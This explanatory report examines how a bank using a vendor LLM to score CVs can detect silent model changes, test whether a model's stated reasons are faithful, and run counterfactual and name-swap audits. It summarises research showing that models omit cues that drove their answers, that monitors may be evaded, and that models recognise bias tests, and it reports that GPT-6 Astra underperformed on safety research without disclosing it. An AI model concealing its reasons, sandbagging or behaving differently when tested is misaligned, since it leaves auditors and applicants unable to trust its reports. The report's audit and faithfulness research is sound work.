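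Ristea and Mavroudis argue that a finding about a model is useful later only if people can tell which system it was about. They see two ways to do this. Outsiders can keep testing the model's behaviour, but a vendor that recognises the test prompts can tune the model to pass them. The other way, which only the vendor can set up, is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware that signs a record of the weights and software behind each answer. Cai and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3% when such a system handled 64 requests at once.

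### What GPT-6 Astra rules out

GPT-6 Astra returns no log probabilities, so a deployer cannot use log-probability tracking. A deployer also cannot use the method based on tied prompts, because OpenAI does not let customers set the model's temperature or switch off its reasoning. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues could not use that method on two endpoints that hid the reasoning, because they never saw the first word the model wrote.

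*API-TAIL* and the rank-based test in *DiFR* (2025) both need the model's weights, which OpenAI has not published for Astra. The *DiFR* test compares each answer from the API with a set of answers, typically 100, from a local copy of the model. A bank using Astra can still run Model Equality Testing, compare text features or rescore a fixed set of its own cases. These tests take more requests but do not need any special output from the vendor.

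### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Public concern about unannounced changes goes back to 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. They found that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its accuracy in deciding whether a number is prime by 24.4% in March but made practically no difference in June. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. OpenAI conceded after an update that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

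In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime (TechTalks, *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities*, 2023). The March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, while the June version almost always guessed that it was not. The decline disappeared when Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not prime.

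The objection is sound, but the bank is concerned with the model's behaviour, and a change in behaviour can turn a pass into a rejection even if the model has lost no ability. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the same post that such drift can break products built on an API. Their criticism is most useful for choosing test cases. If the bank tested only CVs from strong candidates, a model that had merely become stricter would look less accurate, so the test set should include weak, strong and borderline CVs.

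### The bank's own test

The simplest thing for the bank to watch is its pass rate, the share of applicants who score at least 70. Suppose 30% pass and the bank wants to notice a rise to 33%. At 5% significance and 80% power, the number of applications it needs in each period is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.67) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

The bank gets several hundred CVs per advertisement, so it would need about ten advertisements before the change and ten after to detect it. Even then, the pass rate might have risen because stronger candidates applied.

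Suppose the bank scores the same 500 CVs in June and October with the same prompt and settings. Differences between applicants then can't explain a change in scores.

| | Pass in October | Fail in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass in June | 138 | 12 |
| Fail in June | 27 | 323 |

The pass rate has again risen from 30% to 33%. McNemar's test ignores the 461 CVs whose result stayed the same. If nothing had changed, the other 39 should have split about evenly between new passes and new fails. The test statistic is (27 − 12)² / (27 + 12) = 225/39, or about 5.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.016. If the bank treated the two runs as separate groups of 500 applicants, the p-value would be about 0.31 and the bank would not detect the change.

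Before relying on this result, the bank has to find out how many decisions flip when it rescores the set with an unchanged model, which it can do by running the set several times in June, on different days. If two June runs typically differ on about 40 CVs, the 39 flips in October are normal in number, and only their imbalance suggests a change. If June runs differ on only eight, 39 flips would be suspicious even if they split 20 to 19, which would put McNemar's statistic close to zero.

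The June runs also show whether flips happen independently, as the test assumes. If the serving software shifts many scores in the same direction on some days, a split of 27 to 12 may occur often without any change to the model. Random flips can also hide a real shift. With 30 more flips in each direction, the statistic would fall to 225/99, or about 2.3, and the p-value would rise to about 0.13. Scoring each CV several times and using the average score reduces this noise and keeps one unrepresentative baseline run from distorting every later comparison.

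Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. A bank that tests weekly at a 5% significance level has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests are independent. It could use a stricter level, or repeat the run before acting on an alarm. If the vendor's API allows it, the bank could also run one of the cheap tests daily and do a full rescoring when that test raises an alarm.

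### What the bank can write

If a second run confirms the October result, the bank can write that the model's scores on its 500 test CVs changed between two dates, that 15 more CVs passed, and that the bank had not changed its own prompt, settings or code. It cannot write that the vendor replaced the model, because a software update could have had the same effect. The result also does not show that the new scores are worse, or which applicants would have received a different decision.

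If the test finds nothing, the bank can report when it tested, on how many CVs, and how large a change it would probably have caught. It cannot report that the model stayed the same, because a fault may come and go between checks or affect only some requests. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues. Even if none of the 500 decisions flipped, a change could plausibly still flip up to about 0.6% of decisions on similar CVs, or about two people in a round of 300 applicants. The bank would learn even less about CVs unlike those in the set, such as scanned pages or CVs in another language.

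## Do the reasons a model gives show why it decided as it did?

By rescoring a fixed set of CVs, the bank can find out whether scores have moved, but not why an applicant received a particular score. If the bank asks the model why an applicant scored 64, it will nearly always get a fluent answer, such as "strong academic record, but limited experience in credit analysis". Researchers call such an answer faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output. An answer can be sensible and describe the applicant accurately without being faithful.

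### Reasons before and after the answer

A model can give reasons before its answer, in its reasoning text, or afterwards, if the customer asks for a justification. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, each based on all the text so far, so reasoning that comes before the 64 can influence it. A later justification cannot, because the 64 is already part of the text the model is continuing. The bank could test such a justification by sending the conversation back with 82 in place of 64 and asking for the reasons again. If the model gives equally convincing reasons for 82, the bank learned very little from its reasons for 64.

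Customers can rarely read the reasoning a model produces before its answer. OpenAI charges for this reasoning and reports its length, but its API returns the text only in encrypted form, if at all. Anthropic's API also returned an encrypted copy in the spring of 2026, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). The bank can't switch off the hidden reasoning in GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol.

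When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it said it was hiding the reasoning text partly for competitive advantage and partly so that it could monitor reasoning it had not trained to look acceptable to users. The second motive is serious, because training a model to write presentable reasoning could make that reasoning less informative. But the monitoring benefits the vendor's safety staff, and the bank still can't read the text.

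Vendors offer summaries of the model's reasoning instead. OpenAI's interface has had "auto", "concise" and "detailed" settings, though not every model supports them. On OpenAI's forum, JD42 reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that the "concise" setting had stopped returning anything. A bank that relied on that setting would have a gap in its files. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation for its Claude 4 models, a different model wrote the summaries. Google's API offered "thought summaries" on request that year.

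A summary adds a second step at which a reason can be left out. If the summary does not mention the applicant's gap in employment, the bank cannot tell whether the scoring model never wrote about the gap or the summarising model left it out.

Full reasoning text mostly comes with models that a customer can host. Developers in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* noted that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models provide it. A bank that ran one of these models could read and store every word it wrote before giving the 64.

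### Answers with no reasons at all

A decision model picks from answers the customer has fixed in advance, rather than writing text. According to *Google enters decision model market with Gemini Decisions API* (Deutscher, 2026), the startup TypeSafe AI launched the first, Jev, in mid-September 2026. OpenAI released its Decisions API for testing on 6 October and for general use on 22 October, and Google launched its own on 11 November.

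A customer of OpenAI's service sends the evidence, such as a CV, with up to 400 questions about it. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists three types of answer:

- a predicate, which is the probability that a condition is true
- a choice among options that the customer has defined
- a score, which places the input on one of several ordered levels

The service charges $0.10 per million word parts of input and nothing for output, so processing 300 CVs of about 3,000 word parts each would cost the bank about nine cents.

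The answer comes without reasons. Willison (2026), in *Release*, asked the beta version whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals. The reply contained the type of question, its name and a probability of 0.0. Ganglani (2026), in *OpenAI Decisions API Tutorial [2026]* likewise describes typed answers with probabilities, and advises developers to validate those probabilities before relying on them. Google's model scores the options without generating text word part by word part, so it has no written reasoning to disclose.

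Choi and Yu (2026), in *Gemini Decisions API*, advertise "calibrated" decisions, which means that stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a calibrated model gives a probability of 0.9 that a CV shows a finance degree for each of 200 CVs, about 180 of them should show one. The bank can use the probability to judge how far to trust the answer, but not to find which line of the CV produced it, though the probability is easy to mistake for an explanation. The match may also be worse on the bank's CVs than on the vendor's tests.

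Rao (2026) objects in *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers* that these models leave no trace of why they answered as they did, whereas an ordinary language model's longer output often contains the reasoning behind its conclusion. How much a deployer loses by switching to a decision model depends on whether that written reasoning reflected how the language model actually reached its conclusion.

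For CV screening, a decision model might even leave the bank with a better account of its decisions, if the bank asked it narrow questions. A recruiter can read the CV to check the answer to "Does this CV show at least two years of credit analysis?", but nobody can check a score of 64. The bank's own software would have to combine the answers, as with separate scores in a credit decision, because an overall score from the model might not follow from them.

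### Planting a cue

Nobody can read the true cause of an answer directly, so researchers create one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular option, for example a remark that a professor favours option A. If the model switches to the option that the cue suggests, the cue probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the reasoning text mentions it. The simplest measure of faithfulness is

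*F* = (switches where the reasoning mentions the cue) / (all switches to the suggested option)

Some switches would have happened by chance. To allow for this, researchers can look at how often the model switches to some other option that the cue did not suggest. With *n* options, *p* the share of questions on which the model switches to the suggested option and *q* the share on which it switches to any other, the share of switches that the cue really caused is about

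*α* = 1 − *q* / ((*n* − 2) × *p*)

and the corrected measure is *F* / *α*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose there are 100 questions with four options each. The model switches to the suggested option on 40 and to another option on 10, and the reasoning mentions the cue in 14 of the 40. Then *F* is 0.35, *α* is 1 − 0.10 / (2 × 0.40) = 0.875, and the corrected figure is 0.40.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did an early version of this experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 questions from 13 reasoning tasks. In one variant, the correct option in every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The team reviewed 426 explanations for answers that matched a cue, and only one mentioned the cue. The rest gave plausible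 arguments for the wrong option.

Those models wrote out their steps because the prompt asked them to. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) later tested models trained to reason at length before answering. It used six kinds of cue, including a correct answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The models mentioned the cues they used less often on harder questions. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the cue (2,064 word parts) than when it mentioned it (1,439), so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

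The bank's equivalent of a planted cue might be a line at the top of a CV reading "referred by the head of trading". If that line raised a score from 64 to 75 but the reasoning discussed only the applicant's experience, it would have left out the cause of the higher score.

These experiments can show that a model's account left something out, but not that the account is complete. A model that mentions the planted cue every time may still omit other influences. The percentages also come from artificial cues in exam questions, so the bank can't treat 25% as the chance that a given reason is true.

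### Results from 2026

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue, and concluded that faithfulness varies systematically with a model's architecture, its training and the type of cue. The bank therefore can't apply one model's figure to another. A good result when the cue is a professor's opinion also doesn't imply a good result when the cue is an applicant's name or address. Outsiders can't run the same count on the hidden reasoning of a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, because the count requires reading that reasoning.

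Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look there, rather than in its written reasoning, for signs that a hint influenced it. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, small classifiers that read those numbers, to predict whether a model would use a planted hint (*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, 2026). Probes run before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning, and probes run afterwards did better than that language model. So the model's internal state already contained signs of the hint's influence before it began writing.

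In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) also examine a model's internal state. They translate it into words at every layer for each word part of the reasoning, then train a classifier to recognise where the reasoning does not match the computation. They report that the method also works on other datasets and model designs. A vendor could use such methods on its own models, but a customer who receives only text through an API could not.

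The closest evidence to the bank's case comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, whether to interview applicants. Earlier tests had suggested that a simple instruction against discrimination removed bias, but it stopped working when the prompts included realistic details such as a description of the company or a limit on how many people to interview. Interview rates then favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, by up to 12%. Models could also infer an applicant's background from hints such as their college, and the models' reasoning text gave no sign of the bias.

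This is more worrying for the bank than the exam questions, because an auditor who read every reasoning text from such a system would find only remarks about skills and experience, and could wrongly conclude that the system treated applicants alike.

Models' accounts of their own work can also be untrue in other settings. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

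### When a model has to write out its working

Reasoning text can still be good evidence of how a model reached its decision, particularly when the task is too hard to do without writing out intermediate steps. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each word part it produces. On harder problems it has to write down intermediate results and build on them, so the text becomes part of the calculation.

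Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting a model's written reasoning short, or inserting a mistake into it, and checking whether the final answer changed. On some tasks the answer depended heavily on the written steps, while on others the model gave much the same answer whatever the steps contained.

A Google DeepMind team tested models with planted cues in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025). When the team made the cues harder to exploit, so that a model had to work something out before using them, the models' reasoning text showed what they were doing. The team mainly wanted to catch dangerous behaviour that takes many steps, and accepted that in bias audits, reasoning text may be a rationalisation after the fact.

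Scoring a CV is mostly like the second situation. Decision models rate documents on a scale without writing any steps, which is strong evidence that a model doesn't need written steps to score a two-page CV. If the reasoning text mentions communication skills and then gives a score of 64, the remark may not have affected the score.

Written reasoning can be better evidence for the parts of a decision that a model can't work out without writing. Suppose an applicant has had eleven jobs, some of them overlapping, and the bank requires 36 months of credit analysis. A model that had to add up the months in writing would probably rely on its written total, and the bank could check that total against the CV. A mistake there, such as counting an internship twice, would be a real finding. But the model could still go from "41 months" to "64 points" without writing out any steps. Fewer tasks also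 require written working as newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, solve more problems without it.

Reasoning text is also more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If it includes the remark that an applicant "may soon take parental leave", the bank has to investigate, even without proof that the remark affected the score. A remark that the dates on a CV are unreadable also has to be investigated, and a recruiter can confirm it in a minute. The absence of such remarks is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, as the hiring experiment showed.

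### Reporting a stated reason

The bank can truthfully report what the model wrote, as long as it doesn't present that text as the cause of the decision. The right wording depends on what the vendor returned.

| What the bank has | What it can write | What it cannot infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full reasoning text | "Before giving the score, the model stated that the applicant had little experience in credit analysis." | That the lack of experience lowered the score |
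| A summary | "The vendor's summary of the model's reasoning mentions little experience in credit analysis." | What else the model wrote |
| An encrypted copy | "The model produced reasoning that the bank cannot read." | Anything about its content |
| A justification requested afterwards | "When asked after scoring, the model gave little experience as the reason." | That experience played any part |
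| An answer from a decision model | "The model put the probability that the CV shows two years of credit analysis at 0.35." | Which part of the CV led to 0.35 |

The statement "The applicant scored 64 because of limited experience" goes beyond all five. To support it, the bank would need to run a test, such as adding experience to the CV and seeing whether the score rises.

Even the careful wording can mislead an applicant. Someone who reads "the model stated that you have little experience" in a rejection letter will naturally take it as the reason, and may spend a year gaining experience that would not have changed the score. If the bank includes the statement, it should add that it has not checked whether experience affected the result. This would also make clear that the bank has not yet explained the principles "actually applied", which the GDPR requires it to do.

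## What can a deployer learn by varying the inputs?

A deployer that can only call the model can run four kinds of test. One example is adding experience to a CV and scoring it again.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rerun | The same CV, prompt and settings, many times | A spread of scores | How often this CV fails, and how far chance decided the outcome |
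| Counterfactual test | The CV and a copy that differs in one feature, many times each | Two spreads of scores | Whether the feature changes this applicant's chance of rejection, and by how much |
| Name or trait swap | Many CVs, each under names that suggest different groups | Pairs of scores | Whether the system treats the groups differently on average |
| Surrogate model | Hundreds or thousands of CVs whose features vary independently | A simple formula that approximates the scores | Which features weigh most on average |

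### The quantity to measure

The applicant cares about the rejection more than the score, so the bank should measure how much the probability of rejection changes when one feature of the CV changes:

Δ = P(*s* < 70 | *c*) − P(*s* < 70 | *c*′)

Here *c*′ is the applicant's CV *c* with one feature changed. The bank estimates each probability by scoring that version of the CV many times and calculating the share of scores below 70.

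One run of each version of the input is not enough, because scores vary by chance. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares repeated answers before and after an edit to the input, using a shuffling test like those for changed endpoints. The method also handles written assessments, which it compares by similarity of meaning.

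The bank should keep the scores as well as the yes-or-no results. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 CVs for 14 jobs by removing or adding up to three qualifications, and had four open-weight models judge each CV 20 times. For a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the CV lost three required qualifications. When asked for a yes or no instead, the same model shortlisted every version every time, so a bank that recorded only those answers would have concluded that the qualifications made no difference.

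### The applicant who scored 64

Suppose this applicant's CV shows a 14-month gap between two jobs. (The results below are invented.) The bank makes a copy without the gap by moving the earlier job, and everything before it, 14 months later, which keeps the years of experience the same. The bank then scores each version 20 times on the same snapshot with the same prompt, alternating between the two so that any change in the serving software affects both.

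| | Below 70 | 70 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CV as sent | 13 | 7 |
| CV without the gap | 4 | 16 |

The estimate of Δ is 13/20 − 4/20 = 0.45, so the gap raised the chance of rejection by 45 percentage points. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of so uneven a split if the gap were irrelevant. In total 17 of the 40 runs fell below 70, and the probability that exactly 13 of them would come from the original CV is

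C(20, 13) × C(20, 4) / C(40, 17) ≈ 0.0042

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding every other split that is at least as unlikely, in either direction, gives a p-value of about 0.01. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, though 20 runs per version leave its size uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Δ runs from about 0.14 to 0.66.

The original rejection was partly chance. The unchanged CV reached the 70 needed to get through to the recruiter in seven of 20 reruns, and the CV without the gap still fell short four times. The bank can say that the gap made rejection much more likely, but not that it caused this particular score of 64.

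### How much decisions vary between runs

Results like the invented seven passes in 20 are realistic for a borderline CV. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored 572 real CVs for 11 jobs seven times each with two OpenAI models and two decision models, Jev and the open model Laya. They shortlisted five CVs for each job, then checked how much the shortlist changed on a rerun and how much it changed when they added a name or a demographic detail to a CV.

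| Model | Typical spread of one CV's score (standard deviation) | Verdicts that differed from the CV's usual one | Shortlist places lost on a rerun | Shortlist places lost after adding a name or trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 points | 5.6% | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 points | 1.7% | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |
| Jev | 0.50 points | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0–8.2% |
| Laya | 0 points | 0% | 0% | 11.8–23.5% |

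Running GPT-6 Luna again on the same inputs changed the shortlists about as much as varying the inputs did, so the last column alone is not evidence of severe bias. Ties at the cut-off caused part of the variation between runs. *HALF* (2025) found that changing only demographic cues flipped 9.1% of CV decisions by Claude 4 and 37% by a very small Llama model, but such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions flip when nothing changes.

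Suppose the bank's model varied as much as GPT-6 Luna, and its scores followed a bell curve. A CV that falls below 70 in 65% of runs would then average about 68.4, so the applicant's 64 would have been lower than usual. Averaging nine runs for every CV would cut the standard deviation to about 1.4. The process would be more consistent, but this applicant would be worse off, because the average would fall below 70 about 88% of the time.

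Most changes in verdict between identical runs happen near the threshold. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev graded the same chemistry answers five times, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. In every such case, its average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off. The bank could therefore rerun only the CVs that score near 70.

A model's answers can vary even when the input stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put 500 legal questions to three models 20 times each. It defines stability as the share of runs that return the most common answer. For the invented applicant, that share is 13/20, or 65%, where 50% would be a coin toss. A legal expert compared contradictory answers from the same model and found that it had weighed the arguments differently in different runs.

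A system can score consistently and still be useless. Laya gave identical scores every time, but on a separate set of labelled CVs it distinguished suitable from unsuitable candidates barely better than chance. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that an apparent lack of bias may only mean that a model cannot do the task. A model that gave every applicant a score of 75 would show no bias in any name-swap test.

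### Swapping names and other traits

Economists have long sent employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this design to 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs of applications per model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. Among models released from 2024 on, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero or it favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

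Newer models show even smaller differences between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. To check that the method could detect bias, they added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. The advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured.

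Swapping the neighbourhood can have a much larger effect than swapping the name. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) copied 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many minority residents and, in the copies, moved each applicant to a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income. Three of four small open models refused the originals more often than the copies. The widest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not consistently help. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, so a bank using a current commercial model might see smaller gaps.

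An average gap of zero across thousands of CVs can hide differences for individual applicants, as the averages on a model card can. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of Indian surnames associated with protected castes, yet one model scored otherwise identical CVs 55 under one surname and 78 under another. The researchers picked out such pairs after the test, and only reruns could show whether the difference was due to bias or chance.

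If it faced a discrimination claim, the bank could run the name test on the rejected applicant's own CV, but 20 runs per version would usually miss any effect smaller than about 40 percentage points. It would need about 4,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rejection rates of 65% and 62%. At the price per call that Ul Haq and colleagues paid for GPT-6.1 Sol, those runs would cost about $78.

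### Fitting a simple model to many scores

A surrogate model is a simple formula fitted to the inputs and outputs of a complicated system. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, built one for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which a European freelance marketplace was using. They generated 10,800 profiles of software developers covering every combination of skills, experience, daily rate, reputation and other features, and paired each with 16 project descriptions. The model scored all 172,800 pairs out of 10, three times each. They then fitted a linear regression:

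*s* ≈ β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* records one feature, and its β is the average number of points the feature adds or removes. Too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, having no reputation on the platform by 1.2, and very different skills by 0.7. Having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered it by only 0.06. Freelancers also lost points for charging less than the client had offered. Clients probably didn't ask for this penalty, and a deployer could hardly have found it by reading its own prompt.

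The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, but the scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so the typical error was still about 0.4 points out of 10. That is about four points on the bank's scale, too much to tell which side of 70 a borderline CV would fall on. The weights describe the model's usual behaviour, so the bank would still need a counterfactual test for the individual applicant.

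Synthetic profiles let the researchers vary every feature independently, which real CVs don't allow. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice, comes close to this with fewer cases by using a sampling method that keeps the clients' characteristics nearly uncorrelated. But a surrogate that fits well may be hard to read. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the more faithful surrogates had a median of 128 terms, and an applicant could make little use of a formula that long.

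### Why editing a CV is difficult

Some features cannot be varied on their own, and any edit that closes the 14-month gap also changes something else about the applicant. If the bank had extended the earlier job to fill the gap, it would also have added 14 months of experience, and it could not have told which change raised the score. Moving the earlier dates avoids this, but makes the applicant graduate later and seem younger.

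In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) measured how much such bundling can matter. Five models estimated salaries for 2,484 CVs in male and female versions that differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive wording. The male versions got estimates between 0.98% and 2.82% higher on average. The researchers then varied the wording separately on 300 CVs. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for only about a third to three fifths of the gap, and words such as "decisive" and "empathetic" accounted for the rest.

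Some researchers model these connections explicitly. *PopResume* (2026) estimates the effect of gender on a CV's score separately for each pathway, and *LIBERTy* (2026) generates CVs in which gender affects the outcome only through education and work experience. Both depend on assumptions about what influences what, and the bank would have to defend its own assumptions.

Rewording alone can also change a score. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, rewrote 102 invented CVs in different styles and layouts, using an automatic check to reject any version whose facts had changed. The rewriting changed the result of 28% to 46% of comparisons between two candidates. The models were small, and a tie that became a one-point lead counted as a change, so these figures probably overstate the risk for the bank. In *Same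 Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of complaint decisions, restyling changed 3% to 6% of outcomes, while strengthening or weakening the facts changed the rate of payments by more than 70 percentage points. To control for rewording, the bank can test a third version of the CV that keeps the gap but rewords the lines around it. If this version scores like the original, the wording of the edit is unlikely to explain the result.

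Models may also detect an artificial comparison. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under different names, the models described the exercise as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time and ranked all four equally. A single CV with a plausible edit looks more like ordinary work, so the bank should send its test versions one at a time through the software it uses for real applicants.

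### Too many features

A two-page CV has dozens of features that might matter. Testing 20 of them, with 20 runs of each edited version and of the original, takes only 420 calls. But at a 5% significance level, about one of the 20 features would appear to matter by chance even if none did. A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With that correction, the gap, which has a p-value of 0.0095, would remain significant only if the bank had tested five features or fewer. If it had tested 20 and reported only the gap, it would have to confirm the result with fresh runs.

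Features also interact. An employment gap may count against someone with three years' experience but not against someone with 15. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs that could interact. SHAP, a widely used method for attributing an output to its inputs, measures how much the output changes when a feature joins each possible set of the others, then averages the results into one number per feature. Twenty features form more than a million sets, so in practice software estimates the average from a sample.

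Free text makes this harder because someone has to decide what a feature is. If each word is a feature, deleting "2021" produces a CV unlike any the model would normally receive, so the resulting score is weak evidence of how employment gaps affect the answer. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) replaces each word part with a similar one and checks whether the answers change. This keeps the text readable, but replacing "2021" with "2022" might lengthen the gap by a year. Hoffmann and colleagues add that treating such attributions as causes often requires further assumptions. A few deliberate edits to facts the applicant would recognise are more useful to the bank than a score for every word.

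### Results for one version only

Each result applies to the model, prompt and settings that the bank tested, and may not hold for others. Gao, Jiang and Yan found that the racial gap in OpenAI's models was 2.12 points in favour of white names in 2023, 0.61 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and undetectable in March 2026, so a bias audit of the first model would have been wrong about both successors. Roy and colleagues also found that the score that best separated each model's own yes and no answers ranged from 53 to 73, so a threshold of 70 can be strict for one model and lenient for another.

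Ul Haq and colleagues advise repeating such audits after every model update, which the bank can detect by testing whether the endpoint has changed. For an individual complaint, the bank should run the counterfactual test while the snapshot that produced the 64 is still available, and log which version answered. The version can easily go unrecorded, as it did in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, whose main runs called an alias.

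### Behaviour and reasoning

All of these tests show how the system behaves, but they do not show how the model reached its answer. The invented model might mark down a CV with a gap because it associates gaps with unreliability, or because CVs with gaps resemble others that recruiters rejected in its training data. Forty runs cannot show which explanation is right.

To contest the decision, though, a rejected applicant often needs to know that the gap mattered, particularly if it came from illness or parental leave, because the rejection may then be discriminatory whatever the mechanism. To improve their chances next time, they need to know what would have changed the result. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about mortgages, where the reasons for a refusal determine what the applicant must address before applying again. The Court of Justice also suggested a counterfactual explanation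 for profiling cases.

A model's behaviour can also be better evidence than its stated reasons or opinions. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether candidates with employment gaps perform as well as others, and all ten leaned towards yes overall. A bank that relied on such an answer would have ruled out the gap as a cause, and the invented test would have shown that this was a mistake.

The reply helps an applicant contest the decision more than it helps them improve their next application, because they cannot undo a gap in their CV and the bank may be using a different model by the time they reapply. There is also usually more than one counterfactual. Closing the gap might raise this CV's score above 70, but so might adding a professional certificate, and the bank could truthfully report either. An applicant told only about the certificate would not learn that the model had penalised them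 for an illness.

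## What can a contract make the vendor disclose?

The bank can learn how the model behaves by testing it, but only the vendor knows which model served a request, what the filters did and what the hidden reasoning text contained. The bank could demand this information in its contract, but most customers accept the vendor's standard terms without negotiating, and those terms give them very little of it.

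### The standard terms

The table compares what a business gets when it buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The OpenAI column follows its Services Agreement of May 2025. A newer version is dated 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, the newer version keeps the clause on leaving after an update and the limit on liability.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
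| Changes to the service | Email notice if an update materially reduces functionality, then a short right to leave | No clause |
| Changes to the terms | 30 days' notice if OpenAI judges the change material | Effective 30 days after posting |
| Accuracy | No promise; the customer must evaluate the output | No promise; the customer must evaluate the output |
| Audits | One security audit report a year, on request | Security audit reports |
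| Logs | No right to the vendor's logs | No right to the vendor's logs |
| Help with the customer's legal duties | Mainly through a separate data processing addendum | Mainly through a separate data processing addendum |
| Most the customer can usually recover | Fees of the previous 12 months | Fees of the previous 12 months |

The right to leave is limited. After OpenAI's notice, the customer has five business days to decide, followed by 30 days' written notice. If an update made the model score CVs three points lower, the bank would probably get no email, because a stricter model has not lost any functionality. If it did get one, it could leave but could not keep the old model. Leaving might also be expensive. Any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment falls due at once unless the customer terminates "for cause", and the agreement does not specify whether leaving over an update counts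 as cause.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do not mention changes to models. In its documentation, Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but the terms let it end the whole agreement with 30 days' notice.

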